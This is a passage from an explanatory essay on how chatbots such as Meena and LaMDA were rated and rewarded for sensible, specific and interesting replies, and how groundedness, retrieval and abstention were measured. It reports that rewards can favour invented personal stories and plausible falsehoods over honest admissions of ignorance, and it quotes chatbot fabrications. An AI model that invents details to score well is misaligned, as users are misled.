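Meena became more specific without any explicit reward for it. The researchers removed messages that appeared more than 100 times in the training data, which would have included many stock phrases. They also had Meena sample 20 candidate replies and send the most probable one, instead of using beam search to look for the most probable reply overall. When they asked a similar model "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search produced replies such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." One of the sampled replies described moving to Hawaii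 a year ago and studying marine biology at college. The sampled replies are "diverse and content-rich", as Adiwardana and colleagues say, but much of their content is invented personal history.

### What the raters could judge

Five crowdworkers labelled each reply in the test on short conversations. They agreed with one another 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 66% is not very high. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity.

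Other researchers have had similar trouble getting raters to agree. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), agreement about whether replies were informative was only 0.31 on a comparable scale, though this was much higher than agreement about specificity in an earlier version of the survey. The researchers concluded that wording makes a large difference and decided to collect only a single score for overall quality. Agreement about interestingness is also low. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) compares two collections of rated conversations, with alphas of about 0.38 and 0.21.

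Weak agreement between raters matters less for comparing systems than for judging a single reply, because random disagreements largely cancel out over a thousand replies. When Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated one version of Meena seven times in each test, with new replies each time, its SSA typically varied by only one or two percentage points. However, averaging does not remove errors that most raters make in the same direction, and these are likely to include accepting a plausible falsehood.

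On paper, the first question covered falsehoods. Crowdworkers had instructions to mark a reply as not making sense if anything seemed off, including if it was "factually wrong". But the instructions also called for common sense, not research. A rater would reject purple grass, but would notice a wrong date only by happening to know the right one. (For LaMDA, Meena's successor, Google had a separate group of raters look up factual claims.)

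Adiwardana and colleagues published a random sample of Meena's conversations, which contains several errors. Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, then named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck when asked about the main characters. It also said that it surfed regularly because it lived in southern Arizona, which has no coast. A rater who knew something about films or geography could have caught these mistakes, but the transcripts don't show whether anyone did.

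Invented experiences are harder to object to. When another speaker chose Fiji as a favourite island, Meena replied that it had been there once and had never seen anywhere more beautiful. Raters marked this reply as both sensible and specific. Many people have been to Fiji, so nothing in the text gives a reason to doubt the reply, which is an invention only because a computer program produced it. Adiwardana and colleagues intended SSA to measure how human-like a chatbot is, and by that standard the reply deserved its marks.

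The raters also had few facts to check. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2021) classified 50 of the conversations with Meena and 50 of those between people. Both annotators classed 44 of the Meena conversations and 49 of the human ones as mainly small talk. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023), Skantze and Doğruöz attribute this to the instructions. They argue that people who can talk about anything but have no shared purpose tend to make small talk, so the lack of restrictions narrows the range of conversation.

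Adiwardana and colleagues at Google acknowledged this limitation. They noted that their short conversations didn't include questions such as how fast a cheetah is, and suggested that later studies could rate factual correctness separately. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) also listed factuality as a subject for later work. A high SSA is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot is good at small talk, but little evidence of how well it would answer factual questions.

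### Why LaMDA needed a third question

LaMDA had up to 137 billion adjustable numbers, about 50 times as many as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, found that as chatbots improved, it was no longer enough to ask whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific, the two questions behind SSA. In their example, someone asks how to throw a ball. A chatbot could get full marks on both questions by answering that you first pick it up and then throw it. Thoppilan and colleagues preferred an answer that explains how to hold the ball, swing the arm and let go.

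They therefore asked raters whether each reply was interesting. A reply counted as interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity", or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty. They told raters to mark a reply as not interesting if unsure, or if the reply was monotonous and predictable. SSI is the average of the scores for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness.

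The definition doesn't quite match the example. The answer about the ball is better mainly because it contains more useful detail, but raters were asked about attention, surprise and wit. A surprising falsehood could meet the definition more easily than a careful explanation of how to throw.

The order of the questions gives some protection against rewarding colourful nonsense, because only replies that made sense could count as specific, and only specific replies could count as interesting. Five people rated each reply, and at least three had to answer yes for it to pass each question. Grice similarly put truthfulness before informativeness, but here the first requirement is that a reply make sense to raters, which a false reply can do.

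*Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2020) estimated how much different qualities contributed to people's overall ratings of replies. Sensibleness had the largest weight, ahead of specificity, which independently supports putting sensibleness first.

Later descriptions of sensibleness often leave out factual errors. In *LaMDA*, a blog post about the same system, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) explain it as the absence of common-sense mistakes, absurdities and contradictions. Other researchers have since borrowed the questions. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) keeps the tennis example but asks only which replies didn't make sense. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) uses five-point scales, and the top answer for sensibleness is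 that the information is clear and understandable, so a false reply could still get the top rating.

### From rating to reward

The ratings measured Meena after it was built, but Google also used them to train LaMDA. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers rated its replies. Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings, so the same network could both write replies and score them.

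They used the predictions in two ways. First, LaMDA scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from its original training data. The researchers kept the 800,000 that scored well for safety and quality, and fine-tuned LaMDA to produce replies like them. Second, LaMDA used the predictions to choose what to send. It generated several candidate replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety rating, and ranked the rest by this formula:

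score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would say yes. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other qualities because this worked well on all their measures. The score is a reward in the broad sense.

The ratings improved substantially. These are the results for the largest model on the same 1,477 conversations used for Meena:

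| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Full LaMDA, which can also look things up | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Fine-tuning raised specificity far more than increasing model size did. Before fine-tuning, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 46.5% and the largest model scored 49.8%. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score to 74.8%.

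About three-quarters of the full system's replies were still not interesting. But its replies were interesting more often than the comparison replies written by crowdworkers, who had been told to be interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies.

### An example of the ranking

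Suppose someone who has just started guitar lessons asks a chatbot how long it will be before they can play a song. The chatbot has two candidate replies, "I don't know" and "My brother managed one after three weeks, and the neighbours moved out after four." The predictions in this table are made up.

| Reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.92 |
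| Story about the brother | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.05 |

The story loses 0.30 points because raters are a little less likely to think it makes sense, but it gains 0.85 for specificity and 0.58 for interestingness, so it scores 1.13 points higher overall. If its specificity and interestingness predictions stay the same, it scores higher whenever its chance of being rated sensible exceeds about 47%, because 3 × 0.47 + 0.90 + 0.60 is roughly 2.92, the other reply's score.

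That threshold is probably too low. Under the rating rules, a reply that doesn't make sense can't be specific or interesting, so as a reply becomes less likely to make sense, it should also become less likely to be specific or interesting. For the same reason, 0.90 for specificity is strictly too high for a reply with 0.85 for sensibleness, although a network that predicts each rating separately could produce such numbers. Suppose instead that 0.90 and 0.60 are the story's chances of being specific and interesting if it makes sense. Its score is then 4.5 times its chance of making sense. It still wins, by 3.83 to 2.92, but it now needs at least a 65% chance of making sense.

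Either way, a believable story would beat "I don't know", while a bizarre one would lose to it. Increasing the weight on sensibleness would be a clumsy solution. Raters would usually accept both the believable story and "I don't know" as sensible, so with the numbers in the table, the weight would have to rise from 3 to more than 14 before "I don't know" scored higher.

The chatbot has no brother, but this affects the score only if raters would object to it. Google apparently wasn't worried about invented details like this in small talk. Its blog post announcing LaMDA gives an example of a good reply to someone who has just started guitar lessons: "How exciting! My mom has a vintage Martin that she loves to play." Google describes this reply as sensible and specific. It also says it hopes LaMDA's replies will be correct as well as compelling, but the example could be true only if a person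 said it.

The calculation shows only what could happen under the formula. What LaMDA actually did depended on the candidates it generated and the ratings it predicted for them. It did sometimes decline to answer. In one published conversation, a user kept asking whether to buy shares in Ford. LaMDA replied that it was hard to say, suggested a financial adviser, and refused several more times. But its safety training covered financial advice, so this example doesn't show that the quality score alone would have favoured a refusal.

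### Jokes, dull truths and admissions of ignorance

In one conversation, Meena said that a cow had gone to Harvard. When the other person asked what the cow had studied, it answered "Bovine sciences" and added that horses go to "Hayvard". These claims are false, so a rater who applied the words "factually wrong" literally would have to reject them. Adiwardana and colleagues present the exchange as a success. That seems right, since nobody would believe the claims, and common sense is a better way to judge them than a fact-check.

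Human ratings can reward a false claim that sounds plausible. In a draft reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA claimed that she had helped to inspire the painter Joan Miró. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the dates don't fit, because Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, after Miró's active period had ended. A rater who didn't know the dates would probably rate the claim sensible, specific and interesting. Raters had instructions to choose "does not make sense" if in doubt, but a plausible claim about an unfamiliar artist may not raise any doubt. LaMDA dropped the claim only after searching for evidence in a separate step.

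A true but dull answer scores low on interestingness. If the predictions for such an answer were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, its total score would be 3.80, a little below the 4.05 for the story about the brother. The formula doesn't reward falsehood itself, since a true answer as sensible and specific as the dull one, and as interesting as the story, would score 4.35. But a system needs the right information to give an interesting true answer, whereas it can make up an interesting story about almost anything.

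An admission of ignorance can score well if it mentions the subject. Thoppilan and colleagues say that "Me too" is not a specific reply to someone who loves Eurovision, but that adding "I love Eurovision songs" makes it specific. By that standard, "I don't know much about Eurovision" should also count as specific. When someone asked Meena to suggest an Oscar-nominated film, it began "I'm not too familiar with recent Oscar winners", which is clearly specific to that conversation. With predictions of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, an admission like this would score 3.90, almost a point more than "I don't know" and slightly more than the dull but true reply.

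Meena also admitted to not knowing things in words that would fit almost any conversation. It answered a request for a tap-dance song with "Not off the top of my head", and a request for advice on feeling unwell with "I wish I knew. Sorry I can't help." Under the instructions, raters should mark both replies as not specific. Both are at least as honest as the reply about the Oscars, which also claimed that Meena had been wanting to see *The Grand Budapest Hotel*.

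So the ratings penalise an admission of ignorance only when it is in general terms. They also can't distinguish a real gap in a chatbot's knowledge from a pretended one. A chatbot that could list every recent Oscar winner would get the same score for saying it wasn't familiar with them as one that couldn't.

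## Fit to the conversation, detail and support from sources

In the Meena and LaMDA ratings, a specific reply is one closely tied to the conversation. In everyday English, "specific" more often means detailed, so a year is more specific than a century. A reply can have either property without the other, and neither means that a source supports the reply.

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot when a lighthouse opened. The chatbot's only source is a leaflet with two facts: the lighthouse opened in 1862, and the climb to the lamp is 143 steps. (The lighthouse, the leaflet and the replies are all made up.)

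| Reply | Fits the question | Detailed | Supported by the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1862." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "On 4 May 1862." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "In the nineteenth century." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Only a few years ago." | Yes | No | No |
| "The climb is 143 steps." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It has stairs." | No | No | Yes |
| "The first keeper had eleven cats." | No | Yes | No |

Three of the replies have only one quality each: "Only a few years ago" fits the conversation, "It has stairs" is supported by the source, and the line about the cats is detailed. "On 4 May 1862" is harder to classify because the leaflet supports the year but not the day.

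Researchers use "specific" in both senses, sometimes in the same paper. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) say they mean fit to the conversation, "not how concrete the language is". But their system uses a specificity label that measures how rare a reply's words are, which is closer to detail. They also instruct raters to count a vague reply as not specific, so a rater might mark down "In the nineteenth century" even though it answers the visitor's question. Human ratings of specificity therefore probably measure some detail along with fit.

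### Why detail has a cost

"On 4 May 1862" is true only if both the year and the day are right:

P(year and day right) = P(year right) × P(day right | year right)

The last factor is at most 1, so the full date can't be more probable than the year alone. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of being right about the year, and a 10% chance of being right about the day when the year is right, it has a 9% chance of being right about the full date. The full date is as probable as the year only when the day is certain once the year is known. A statement that joins two others with "and" is called a conjunction, and it is never more probable than either of its parts.

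The risk of including a false detail grows as an answer gets longer. If an answer contains ten independent details, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

This rule compares a claim with a less detailed version of the same claim. Given the same information, adding detail can't make a claim more likely to be true. The rule doesn't imply that detailed replies are usually less accurate than vague ones. Someone who gives an exact date has often looked it up, and "Only a few years ago" is both vague and false.

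A reply can fit the question better without making riskier claims. "I don't know when the lighthouse opened" fits better than "I don't know", but it makes no extra claim about the lighthouse. Replacing "The climb is 143 steps" with "In 1862" also improves the fit, and the leaflet supports both. A reward for fit can still encourage risky claims indirectly, because some questions ask for detail. If the visitor wanted the exact day, a full answer would have to name one.

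### Counting supported replies

Thoppilan and colleagues measured support separately from specificity, using two scores for LaMDA:

groundedness = replies whose claims have support ÷ replies that make claims

informativeness = replies whose claims have support ÷ all replies

Only claims about the external world count, and the support must come from an authoritative or known source. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, of which 40 make such claims, and sources support the claims in 30. Its groundedness is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its informativeness is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Replies such as "That's a great idea" lower informativeness but don't affect groundedness. The table compares this chatbot with three other invented ones.

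| Chatbot | Replies with claims | Replies with supported claims | Groundedness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 | 30 | 75% | 30% |
| A cautious one | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| A talkative one | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| One that only outputs "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |

The last chatbot has no groundedness score because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Groundedness therefore doesn't penalise "I don't know", while it counts towards informativeness no more than any other reply without a supported claim. Informativeness subtracts nothing for unsupported claims, so the talkative chatbot scores highest on it even though half of its replies with claims lack support. Using groundedness alone as a reward would push a chatbot towards near-silence, while using informativeness alone would push it towards guessing.

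Neither score measures detail, so a reply with one supported fact counts as much as a reply with five. A supported claim can also be false, since its source can be wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that users can at least judge a claim by the reliability of its source.

Groundedness didn't require sources for one large class of claims, those about people unknown to the public, because LaMDA might improvise a persona. "I baked three cakes last week" was therefore exempt, while a claim about when Julius Caesar was born needed a source. The exemption makes sense for small talk and role-play, where there is nothing to look up. However, it also covers the inventions that a quality score can most easily reward, such as the story about the brother's guitar lessons in the earlier ranking example, which would not affect groundedness.

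Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, also at Google, took a stricter view in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021). They were building chatbots to inform people and counted an invented personal remark such as "I love dogs, too!" as a hallucination.

A persona can also make claims about the real world. Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA play Mount Everest and teach people about the mountain. In one reply it said it was over 29,000 feet tall, which is in character but easy to check. Crowdworkers judged 91% of its messages consistent with the role and 65% helpful. About 30% of its replies contained facts with no known source.

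### Looking up a claim before replying

Retrieval means finding relevant text and giving it to the model to use in its reply. LaMDA had access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowdworkers with the same tools checked claims in conversations and rewrote replies to include sourced information. Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate these searches and corrections.

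In the finished system, LaMDA first drafts a reply, then generates text that begins with a marker for either the tools or the user. If the marker is for the tools, the program runs the rest of the text as a query, adds the result to LaMDA's input, and has LaMDA generate text again. This repeats until LaMDA generates text marked for the user, which the program sends as the reply, or reaches a limit on the number of queries. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and LaMDA corrects the number.

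This loop removed the false claim that Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró. LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got an extract from an Australian gallery's website about how late in life she began exhibiting. It repeated the query and got another extract from the same page, about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture. The final reply left out Miró, included the flower arrangement and linked to the page.

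LaMDA dropped the claim about Miró because the search had found no evidence for it, even though neither extract contradicted it. This is a stricter test than dropping only claims that a source contradicts. The replacement was a surprising detail about the same artist, so raters might have found it just as specific and interesting. The search had given LaMDA new information, whereas the film chatbot had gained none when mutual information replaced "I don't know" with "Peter".

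The full LaMDA system scored 73.2% on groundedness, so more than a quarter of its replies with claims about the external world lacked support. It gave web addresses for its sources in 65% of the replies that needed them. Crowdworkers who could use the search tools did much better than LaMDA on groundedness and informativeness, but LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers who had to rely on memory.

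LaMDA's results also provide evidence that rewarding specificity need not make replies less supported by sources. Before adding retrieval, Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned the model for safety and for the quality ratings, including specificity. All six of their main measures rose, including groundedness and informativeness. A chatbot could improve its groundedness just by making fewer claims, but LaMDA evidently didn't do that, since its informativeness also rose. Training it to look things up then raised groundedness further.

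This result shows that training that includes a substantial reward for specific and interesting replies can make a chatbot's claims better supported overall. It doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding specificity, because the same fine-tuning also rewarded sensibleness and safety and used a filtered set of conversations. Any of these could have improved groundedness enough to hide a harmful effect of the specificity reward.

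### When the source doesn't answer the question

Rashkin and colleagues studied chatbots that must base their replies on a given passage of text. They used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one crowdworker could consult Wikipedia. That worker's replies often went beyond the source. Of the 73,571 replies in the training data, 44% were in the first person, and a classifier labeled only 23% as implied by the source. A chatbot trained to imitate these replies learns to add opinions and personal stories.

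The researchers labelled each training reply with three properties: whether it used the first person, how many of its words came from the source, and whether the classifier rated it as implied by the source. The model learned what replies with each label look like. When using the chatbot, the researchers set the labels to no first person, high word overlap and implied by the source. They also tried resampling, in which the system generates replies until one passes all three checks, up to a limit of ten.

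Human raters scored 100 replies from each version on a scale of 1 to 5 for relevance (how well the reply suited the conversation) and faithfulness (how fully the source supported the reply).

| Version | Relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| With labels | 4.66 | 4.64 |
| With resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 |
| With both | 4.82 | 4.42 |

The labels raised faithfulness by almost one point but lowered relevance by 0.18, so better support from sources came with a slightly worse fit to the conversation. Combining the labels with resampling kept most of the faithfulness gain and lost almost no relevance.

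Some replies show the trade-off more clearly than the averages. In one conversation, a speaker mentions riding a unicycle, and the other person says they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard. The source sentence is about people using unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking. An ordinary model replied sympathetically but didn't use the source. The model with labels copied the source sentence, so its reply was fully supported but ignored the other person's remark.

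In another conversation, someone asked when a chemist made the perfume Chanel No. 5. The ordinary model answered that he was making it in the 1920s. The model with labels copied a long sentence about Chanel wanting a scent for the liberated spirit of that decade. The copied sentence has more detail and better support, but the short answer fits the question better.

Chawla and colleagues showed that it is easy to raise contextual specificity at the expense of attribution, their term for support from the source, or the reverse. They trained a model on the same conversations, then hid some of the words in its input. When they hid parts of the source, the replies scored higher for contextual specificity and lower for attribution. Hiding parts of the conversation had the opposite effect.

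Both measures were automatic. Attribution was the probability, according to a classifier, that the source implied the reply. Specificity was how likely DialoGPT, Microsoft's chatbot, was to give that reply next. A system can get a perfect attribution score by copying the source, and a very high specificity score by ignoring the source and using DialoGPT's own reply. With the scores from these two strategies each set to 1, replies written by people scored only 0.19 for attribution and 0.30 for specificity, while an ordinary trained model scored 0.64 and 0.39. The scores are therefore poor targets for training, because they rank people's replies so low.

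Chawla and colleagues then tested whether planning would help. Their system generates a plan, such as a list of key words or a set of labels, and then writes a reply to match. A separate editing model can revise the plan to raise the two automatic scores. For plans made of labels, nine rounds of editing raised the automatic attribution score from 0.54 to 0.80. But human ratings rose only from 0.83 to 0.87 for attribution and fell from 0.75 to 0.72 for specificity.

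The human ratings for plans made of key words were almost the same as those for the ordinary model:

| System | Specificity, human ratings | Attribution, human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Model with labels from Rashkin and colleagues | 0.718 | 0.907 |
| Planning with key words | 0.770 | 0.873 |

The standard errors were about 0.02 on both scales, so planning made no clear difference. The model with labels again had better support and a worse fit, though these differences were also small.

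An example from Chawla and colleagues shows how this kind of optimisation can remove an honest admission of uncertainty. Someone asks whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts, but the source sentence is about the length of iguanas. With the original plan, the system replied that it wasn't sure, but that iguanas can range in length including their tail. With the edited plan, the reply began with "yes" instead. Iguanas do have teeth, but nothing in the source supports that answer. Chawla and colleagues say the original reply was more apt, and suspect that editing exploited DialoGPT's preference for short, bland replies. The editor had also changed a label in the plan from "personal" to "objective", which means no first person. That label is meant to prevent invented experiences, such as "I love dogs, too!", but it equally discourages "I'm not sure".

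In all of these cases except the perfume one, the source lacked what the other person wanted. Chawla and colleagues also found it hardest to achieve both fit and support when the source didn't directly answer the question. In the lighthouse example, fit and support conflict only when the visitor asks for the day rather than the year, and a source that gave the day would remove the conflict.

### Web search in current chatbots

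Web search lets a chatbot look for a better source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how much this helps with difficult questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and computer programming. They asked each chatbot a question and two follow-ups, and told it to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge read the cited sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge instead checked whole replies for software packages and functions that don't exist.

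The table shows hallucination rates as percentages, with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

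Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming.

These rates don't measure how often the chatbots make false claims in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and counted a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of search, because the chatbots without it had to cite sources from memory. The judge was reasonably reliable. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

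For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from claims that the source didn't support:

| Chatbot | Bad reference | Content without support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references. It also made unsupported content less common, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still contained some. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The claim cites the right paper and correctly describes the questions as challenging and diverse, but adds that they cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. The added detail makes an otherwise accurate sentence false, as the conjunction rule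 allows, and the real citation makes the mistake harder to notice.

Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the chatbots couldn't open from their search results. A chatbot could find a paper without being able to check its contents. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two chatbots.

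Chatbots make far fewer errors on easier questions, even without search. GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate on FActScore, a test based on biographies, was 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On two sets of questions about well-documented topics, the rate fell with search from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8%.

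*WildSEEK* (2026), which evaluates how chatbots handle requests for information, found that search didn't meaningfully improve factuality for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Search did reduce some other failures, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Chatbots with search also sometimes invent the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight chatbots with search invented 4.8% of the addresses they cited. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. A possible explanation is that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, but the researchers couldn't check this.

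Newer models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts. These results don't separate the effect of search from that of other improvements.

Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but say it is not a complete solution. A search cannot find an answer that does not exist. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rested on a false assumption, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or were ambiguous, such as what the capital of Georgia is. The researchers counted either a plain "I don't know" or a request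 for clarification as an abstention.

With search, the average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the models correctly abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. Much of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

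When Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling. Models abstained much more reliably when the retrieved text contained evidence that the question had no answer.

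## "I don't know" as an evasion and as an honest report

When a question has no answer, "I don't know" is a good reply, and Xie and colleagues counted it as correct. Researchers working on early neural chatbots treated the same reply as a fault. Both judgments can be right, because a chatbot can say "I don't know" whether or not it has an answer.

### Four cases

Suppose a visitor asks two copies of the same chatbot the question about the lighthouse. One copy has the leaflet with the opening date, and the other has no information about the lighthouse. Each copy can answer or decline.

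| Has the leaflet? | Reply | What the reply is | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "In 1862." | A useful answer | Yes |
| Yes | "I don't know." | An evasion | No |
| No | "I don't know." | An honest report | No |
| No | "In 1871." | A fabrication | Yes |

"Evasion" here means only that the chatbot had the information and didn't give it. It implies nothing about a motive.

Someone rating specificity sees the conversation and the reply, but not the leaflet. Even a careful rater has to give the evasion and the honest report the same mark, because they look identical. When the rating is used as a reward, it favours answering over declining by the same amount for both copies. This pushes the copy with the leaflet towards giving a useful answer and the copy without it towards inventing one.

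Early researchers could overlook the difference between an evasive and an honest "I don't know" because they generally assumed a better reply was available. Adiwardana and colleagues added the specificity question to Meena's ratings to stop chatbots from "hiding behind vague replies", which suggests that the chatbot has something better to offer. This assumption is usually fair in small talk, since almost any speaker can find something to say about tennis. Khayrallah and Sedoc made it explicit by testing models on replies from the models' own training data. But the assumption fails when someone asks a chatbot for its name and it doesn't have one.

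To tell an evasion from an honest report, a grader needs information beyond the reply. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when AI agents should decline to act, lists three questions that researchers ask about abstention: whether the question is answerable, whether the model can answer it, and whether the model should. An answer key settles only the first. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, uses such a key. Under its grading instructions, declining may be inappropriate if the expected answer is "Wood", but is correct if the expected answer is "Sorry, I don't know". Using a key is clearly better than rating the reply alone, but a grader following it would still penalize a robot that declined because it really couldn't identify the material.

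More elaborate wording doesn't make it clear whether "I don't know" is evasive or honest either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained with penalties for wrong answers. Some abstentions avoided an error, while others were on questions that models trained with lower penalties often answered correctly. The wording was similar in both groups. The researchers expected this, because a model can't check the correct answer and can only decide whether to abstain by how difficult the question seems.

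### Four ways to express uncertainty

Now suppose the visitor wants the exact day the lighthouse opened, and the leaflet gives only the year. These are four possible replies, marked according to the instructions for rating Meena:

| Type | Reply | Specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare admission | "I don't know." | No |
| Blanket hedge | "I could be wrong, but it was 4 May 1862." | Yes |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | No |
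| Informative admission | "It was in 1862, but the leaflet doesn't give the day. A local newspaper from that year might." | Yes |

A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim, and a blanket hedge is one the chatbot adds to everything. A refusal usually means the chatbot shouldn't answer, for example because the request is dangerous. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusing from abstaining for lack of knowledge, though a user who gets only "I can't help with that" may not be able to tell which the chatbot is doing.

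In an informative admission, the chatbot says what it knows, what it doesn't know and where to look. Raters scoring specificity would mark this reply as specific, as they would Meena's reply about the Oscars. But they would also mark the hedged reply as specific, because its invented date is specific with or without the hedge. An informative admission can also contain inventions, such as a newspaper that never existed.

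Current tests define abstention differently. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) counts "I don't know", requests for clarification, replies that point out a false assumption, and other expressions of high uncertainty. The robot test doesn't count a hedged guess such as "Most likely red" as abstention. Abstention rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, and a single rate can combine bare admissions with informative ones.

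It matters to readers whether "I don't know" is an evasion or an honest report. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, trained two small language models to explain why a question has no definite answer. One example question asks what animal is at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, which has a fruit there instead. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, then had each model turn thousands of other answerable questions into unanswerable ones and explain what was wrong with the new versions. They discarded rewrites that were too similar to the originals and fine-tuned each model on the rest.

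People then rated replies from one of the models, Vicuna. On questions that lacked necessary information, the original model averaged 0.95 for honesty but only 0.10 for helpfulness. After the training, it averaged 1.65 and 1.30. So replies can be fairly honest and almost useless, and explaining the problem can improve both scores. But these questions were themselves flawed, and a model that can spot a false assumption may still be poor at recognising that it doesn't know the answer to a good question.

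To create *FaithDial*, a training dataset for chatbots, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to edit conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, where 71.4% of the replies that should have drawn on the source contained unsupported material. When the source didn't answer a question, the edited reply had to admit this and then continue with something the source did contain. In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The speaker originally replied that they absolutely love it. In the edited version, the speaker replies as a bot that can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and explains how surfers ride a wave.

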